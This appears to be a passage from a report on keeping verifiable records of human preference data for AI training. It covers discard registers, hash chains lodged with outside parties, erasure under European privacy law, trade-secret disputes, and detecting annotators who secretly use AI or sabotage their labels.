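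The register includes a random sample of the rows the developer discarded under each rule, because a written reason doesn't show whether the rule removed rows it shouldn't have. With 400 rows, an auditor can estimate the share of wrongly discarded ones to within about five percentage points. The sample is less useful for rare problems. If one discarded row in 1,000 contains evidence of a serious fault, a sample of 400 has only a 33% chance of including any such row. Text takes so little space that many developers could keep every discarded row, so the sample is a minimum for those who want to limit how much personal data they hold.

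The developer must not choose the sample, because it could pick only rows that make the filter look good. An outsider can prevent this by supplying a random number after the developer has fixed the list of discarded rows, and software can use that number to pick the sample.

In the human part of their Skywork project, Liu and colleagues discarded a pair if the annotator couldn't tell which answer was better. This makes sense for training, but the discarded pairs are evidence of where people have no clear preference. Keeping a sample of them would let someone check whether they were really ambiguous or only difficult.

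The register also needs a date for reconsidering each decision. *Appraisal Guidance for the Preservation of Research Data* (Dorey, Hurley and Knazook, 2022) suggests setting a date at the first appraisal or reviewing everything at fixed intervals, for instance ten years after deposit. It found little sign that data repositories do this routinely. For preference data, a model's retirement is a better trigger for review than a fixed date. A developer should keep a batch and its samples at least until every model trained on them has been retired, and for some time afterwards in case of complaints.

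### Chaining the batches together

An auditor also needs to know that nobody has rewritten these records since. When a batch closes, the developer calculates three kinds of hash with a standard function such as SHA-256:

$$r_i = \text{SHA-256}(s_i \,\|\, \text{row}_i), \qquad D_t = \text{SHA-256}(r_1 \,\|\, r_2 \,\|\, \cdots \,\|\, r_n)$$

$$H_t = \text{SHA-256}(D_t \,\|\, M_t \,\|\, H_{t-1})$$

The symbol $\|$ means joining two pieces of text. Each row $i$ has its own hash $r_i$, computed using a secret random string $s_i$, called a salt, which matters for erasure. $D_t$ covers all the row hashes in batch $t$. $M_t$ is a hash of the batch's description and any new entries in the log and the register. The batch's final hash $H_t$ combines $D_t$ and $M_t$ with $H_{t-1}$, the previous batch's final hash. The chain starts from $H_0$, a hash of the whole programme's description.

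Suppose an engineer changes one label in batch 3 after batch 10 has closed. That changes the row's hash, then $D_3$, and then every $H_t$ from $H_3$ to $H_{10}$. But the developer holds all the files and could recalculate the whole chain in seconds, so the chain protects against tampering by the developer only if an outsider, such as a university library, receives each new $H_t$ on the day the batch closes. The outsider needs to store only a short string and never sees the comparisons.

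*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) proposes nearly the same construction for training runs. An auditor recalculates the dataset's hash, replays the chain, checks the starting and finished models against their hashes, and looks for contradictions between the entries and the reported results.

If the hashes match, nobody has altered, inserted or removed a batch or its description since the developer lodged the last hash. The match doesn't show that the descriptions were true or that the developer entered every batch. To reveal missing batches, the data company can number its deliveries and keep its own hash of each. A developer could also lodge different chains with two outsiders, so it should announce in advance where it will lodge its hashes.

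*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) points out that a trivial change in wording produces a completely different hash, even if the meaning is identical. Removing a stray space or saving a file in another format has the same effect. The developer therefore has to keep the original file and log each conversion as an event.

### A sample record

The following entries describe one batch from an invented programme.

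| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Programme | Feedback for the assistant "Alder", from January 2026 |
| Series 4 | Opened 2 March, when instructions v5 replaced v4 |
| Instructions v5 | Prefer direct answers and penalise unnecessary warnings. Approved by the head of policy after complaints about evasive medical answers |
| Pool 2 | Nurses and pharmacists in Ireland and Kenya, recruited by data company B; $35 an hour; 20-question test; no AI tools |
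| Models | Alder 2.3 against Alder 2.4; temperature 0.8; system prompt 11; random order on screen |
| Batch 10 | 12,000 comparisons by 140 annotators, closed 13 March |
| Event 41, filtering | 16 March: script removed 640 rows completed in under ten seconds, leaving 11,360 |
| Event 42, relabelling | 17 March: two reviewers reversed 90 labels; both versions kept |
| Event 45, training | 23 March: reward model 3 trained on batches 1–10 after filtering |
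| Event 49, deletion | 2 April: 14 rows deleted at an annotator's request, leaving 11,346 |
| Register entry 6 | Reason for event 41: suspected careless work. Random sample of 400 rows kept |
| Hash | $H_{10}$, lodged with a university library on 13 March |

The auditor can see how the data company recruited, tested and paid the annotators, and can use the annotators' ID numbers to check whether a few people gave most of the labels.

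Version 5 of the instructions applied to every row. Only the instructions changed on 2 March, so comparing this batch with the last one under version 4 shows roughly what the new wording did, if the prompts are similar. In the invented example of two rounds that cancel out, dividing the labels by instruction version would have separated the two sets from the start.

**Which models and settings produced the answers?** Each row names the version behind each answer, and the series description supplies the settings.

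**What was discarded, relabelled or merged, by whom and why?** Suppose the auditor reads the 400 sampled rows and finds 60 in which the answers were so short that ten seconds was enough. Then about 15% of the 640 rows, or 96, were probably sound. The auditor can also compare the 90 reversed labels with the originals. The record contains no merging events.

**Is this the file that was collected, and did the named model train on it?** The auditor can directly check the 11,346 rows still in use and the 400 in the sample, 11,746 in total. Only the row hashes remain for the other 254, but these are enough to recalculate $D_{10}$ and compare the result with the library's copy of $H_{10}$. The entry recording that the named model trained on the file is only the developer's statement.

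### Existing software and practice

Much of the necessary software exists. PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, represents a file's history using entities (such as files), activities (such as a filtering run) and agents (the people or programs responsible). An engineer can use it to record which script produced which file from which batch, so it suits the event log. It has no dedicated place for the reasons behind a decision or for a sample of rejected rows, so the appraisal register needs its own fields for these.

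JSON-LD is a format for writing such statements in which each field name links to a published definition, which helps an auditor compare two companies' records. Vonderhaar, Procko and Elvira (2026), in *Embedding Provenance in Computer Vision Datasets with JSON-LD*, use it to store an image's history inside the image file, so the two aren't easily separated. Their example is a generated picture of two dogs, stored with the model version, prompt, random seed and date. They entered this information by hand and expect difficulties with hundreds of thousands of images even if software does the work.

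Embedding the record in each row would also keep a comparison's history attached when someone copies it into a mixture. But embedding the full record would repeat the same instructions thousands of times, and any correction would have to reach every copy. A sensible compromise is to embed only the facts that vary between rows, plus a permanent link to the series description.

Other tools cover particular stages. *onPanda* (2026) describes an annotation tool that comes close to the scheme for individual rows. When an annotator corrects an answer, the software saves every intermediate version and logs the operation, the time and the sampling settings. The listed log fields omit the annotator and the version of the instructions. The tool also turns corrections into preference pairs, in which the rejected answer is typically an earlier version of the chosen one. An auditor would need to know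 that nobody chose between two independent answers. MLflow2PROV, which *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) recommends for audit trails, extracts the history of training experiments from tools that engineers already use.

None of the developers in the earlier cases has published records that match the whole scheme. Arena's changelog resembles part of the event log, and PRISM's rows contain most of the fields the scheme requires. Companies may keep more internally. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) reports seeing instruction guides, Slack channels and a rating system that OpenAI's contractors use to judge ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI therefore has material for several of the records in the scheme, whether or not it keeps old versions.

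### Cost and trade secrets

The scheme takes staff time. In Lambert's example, a six-week contract for preference data costs about $500,000. If a records specialist earns $100,000 a year and spends half of those six weeks on the scheme, the salary adds about $5,800, or a little over 1%. This estimate leaves out the cost of changing the labelling software, which could be larger at first but doesn't recur with every contract. A small laboratory could start with dates, annotator numbers, instruction versions, model versions and counts of discarded rows, and add the rest later.

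Reconstructing the records afterwards may take more work than keeping them from the start, or may be impossible. *IndustryLLM* (2026), a paper about a model for industrial procurement, lists the documentation needed to connect its examples to the training data, including raw scores, excluded items and decision thresholds. It then acknowledges that nobody has established those links.

Trade secrets are a more serious obstacle. Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). A federal court refused to block the law while the case continues. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the court found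 xAI's claim that the state was taking its property too abstract. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that on 18 November xAI asked the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to reverse that refusal, and that the appeals court had published no decision ten days later. Anthropic and OpenAI have published their summaries, according to Hattingh, a commentator at the Institute for Law & AI.

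The case may settle little about preference data, because a high-level summary contains far less than this scheme records. But the scheme doesn't require publication. The developer lodges only a hash, which reveals only when a batch closed, and shows the records to an auditor in confidence. A company could still refuse to admit an auditor, but if a court later ordered it to produce the records, the lodged hashes would at least show whether it had changed them.

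### Erasing data from a permanent record

European law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, subject to exceptions, which can conflict with a chain of hashes meant to prevent changes. Erasure requests may come from annotators, who left their choices and sometimes their own writing in the records, or from users whose conversations the annotators read. According to *Inside 'Project Lily'*, OpenAI removes usernames and filters out personal details before its contractors see a conversation, but it acknowledges that some details get through. Contractors also sometimes see a summary of what the chatbot remembers about the user.

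The salts let a developer erase a row without breaking the chain. The developer deletes the row's text, its salt and any backups, but keeps the row hash and logs the deletion. Anyone can still calculate $D_t$ from the list of row hashes, so the other rows remain verifiable. Without a salt, the remaining hash could reveal what the developer had erased. If the two answers were public and the only unknown was which one the annotator chose, someone could hash both possibilities and see which one matched it.

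This approach follows one of the options in the 2026 guidelines on blockchains from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators. A blockchain is a public or shared chain of hashes that many computers store, so the problem is similar. According to the guidelines, nobody should be able to link a salted hash to the original data after the salt is deleted, if the salt was long, random and never leaked. Until the salt is deleted, the hash counts as personal data. Under the guidelines, technical impossibility is also no excuse, so a developer can't design an unchangeable record and then refuse requests on that ground.

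Names in a Slack message would become part of $M_t$, so the developer has to salt and hash such messages separately too. The developer must also apply the same requests to the sample in the appraisal register. Publishing unsalted hashes of withdrawn rows would help other people find those rows in mixtures, but it could also expose what the rows contained. For personal data, the developer should instead contact the known holders of copies.

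A developer could also misuse erasure to remove awkward labels. The log would show how many rows the developer deleted, and the data company could keep an independent count of erasure requests to compare against. Deleting 14 of 12,000 rows would be unremarkable, but deleting 3,000 in the week before an audit would need an explanation.

### When the developer certifies itself

The developer writes nearly every record in the scheme, and hashing an entry doesn't show that it was true when written. Signatures from a trusted system don't fully solve this problem. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that they move the reader's trust from the model to whoever vouches for it. If someone corrupts the signing system or the training environment, a sabotaged model can come with valid records.

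The best safeguard against false records is to divide the record-keeping. The labelling software writes the log automatically, the data company signs each delivery, and the library holds the hashes. A false record would then usually require more than one party to lie. An auditor can also check the records without warning, for example by asking randomly chosen annotators which instructions they had last week.

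Auditors could also test the records by submitting their own comparisons through the ordinary interface, using accounts that the developer can't recognise, and checking whether the labels are kept. If an auditor submits 50 comparisons and the developer secretly drops 10% of all labels at random, the chance that all 50 remain is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. The same test can reveal reversed labels. It wouldn't catch a developer who drops only one kind of answer unless the auditor's comparisons include that kind.

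It is harder to check whether a named model was trained on the file. The auditor can rerun the filtering and merging scripts, which give the same output every time, and confirm that the closed batches produce the file the developer says it used. Repeating the training is less conclusive. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that most training involves randomness, so even someone with the full recipe can't expect to reproduce the model exactly.

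Two kinds of tool reduce the need to trust the developer at this stage. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a platform to which engineers submit a model, a dataset and settings. The platform runs the training itself and produces a signed list of hashes of the inputs and outputs. This works if someone independent operates the platform. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* proposes mathematical proofs of which batches a training program used. According to the paper, provenance records show which datasets were eligible, while proofs show which ones the program used. Even a complete proof starts from the existing dataset, so it can't show how the labels were produced.

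### Annotators who secretly use AI

The chain of custody begins when a label reaches the developer's server. By then, the annotator may have asked a chatbot which answer was better and copied its choice.

The newest measurement suggests that AI-assisted submissions are rare on one good platform. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers with their records on Prolific, the site that PRISM used. The workers had used ChatGPT for 1% of their 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026, and the rate didn't rise over time.

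Less reassuringly for preference data, more than half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's AI detector doesn't examine. Workers were about as likely to be paid with AI help as without it (99.6% against 99.7%), and they were paid for all 60 assisted submissions that had a payment decision and instructions explicitly banning AI. The true rate of AI use could be higher, since most of these workers also used other chatbots, or lower, since the study included only people who used ChatGPT every week.

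Rates of suspected AI use also vary widely between platforms. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a survey in mid-2025 and suspected AI-written answers from under 10% of participants on Prolific but over 80% on Mechanical Turk. They had only 250 participants and could not confirm their suspicions. Estimates for fully automated respondents vary too. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study, funded by Prolific, that flagged fewer than 1% of responses from twelve companies but about 16% from a thirteenth. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found that between 6% and 41% of participants failed its tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. The record for each annotator pool should therefore name the platform. Anthropic collected HH-RLHF before ChatGPT's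 release, so its use of Mechanical Turk is less worrying than it would be today.

None of these studies examined the contractors who label data for the leading developers, and the evidence about them is anecdotal. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) reports that companies working for OpenAI have dismissed several contractors for using AI to do their work. One internal document tells reviewers not to use AI detectors, because they are unreliable, and to judge the overall pattern of someone's work instead.

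Secret use of model suggestions does more damage than random errors. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found in an experiment with 410 annotators that people who saw a model's suggested labels shifted their own towards them. Models' scores rose sharply when the team evaluated them against these labels. A developer could mistake the higher scores for evidence that its model had learned what people want.

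The scheme can't prove that a person made a judgement, but it can limit the damage when someone uses AI instead. In the Prolific study, 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the AI-assisted submissions. A developer that catches one of these workers can use the annotator number to find everything that person labelled. This is even more important in small pools. About 20 Mechanical Turk workers produced roughly 80% of Anthropic's early data, so one person using AI could have affected about 4% of it.

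Suspect labels should stay in the records with a flag, because the suspicion may be wrong. Researchers don't always do this. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 44 researchers who had noticed AI-written answers in their crowdsourced data. Of these, 57% had excluded such answers, 27% had kept and flagged them, and 14% had kept some without special treatment.

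With annotators' consent, developers could also record signs of AI use during the task, such as switching to another browser tab. Xu and Malkin found copying and pasting to be a fairly reliable sign, but an annotator can click A or B without pasting anything. A stronger check is to have supervised annotators judge a random sample of the same pairs and see whether their choices are less like a chatbot's than the original annotators' choices were. Where AI help is allowed, as in the Skywork project, the pool record should list the permitted models and the rules for using them.

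### Accurate records of poor judgements

An annotator can obey every rule, work without AI and still judge badly. Records can't correct poor judgment, but they make it easier to measure. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the usual check, comparing annotators with an expert, works poorly for preferences because people may legitimately disagree, so there is often no true label. The paper proposes checking whether annotators agree with themselves instead.

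Their model assumes that an annotator either considers a pair carefully or picks at random. Suppose also that careful judgements never change. If an annotator is careful with a share $\eta$ of the pairs and sees each pair twice, the two labels match with probability

$$\eta^2 + \frac{1-\eta^2}{2} = \frac{1+\eta^2}{2}$$

The first term covers pairs that the annotator considered carefully both times, and the second covers the rest, which match half the time by chance. An annotator who is always careful matches 100% of the time, one who is careful 80% of the time matches 82%, and one who always guesses matches 50%. Real annotators also change their minds about close calls, so a low rate justifies a closer look but doesn't prove carelessness. An auditor can calculate the rate only from repeated pairs with annotator numbers.

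Consistency checks can also miss deliberate sabotage. One contractor told Cox about sometimes choosing at random and sometimes deliberately picking the worst answer to sabotage the training. The repeats would expose the random choices, but someone who always picked the worst answer would get a perfect score. To catch that person, an auditor has to compare their labels with other people's judgements of the same pairs, and then read the answers.
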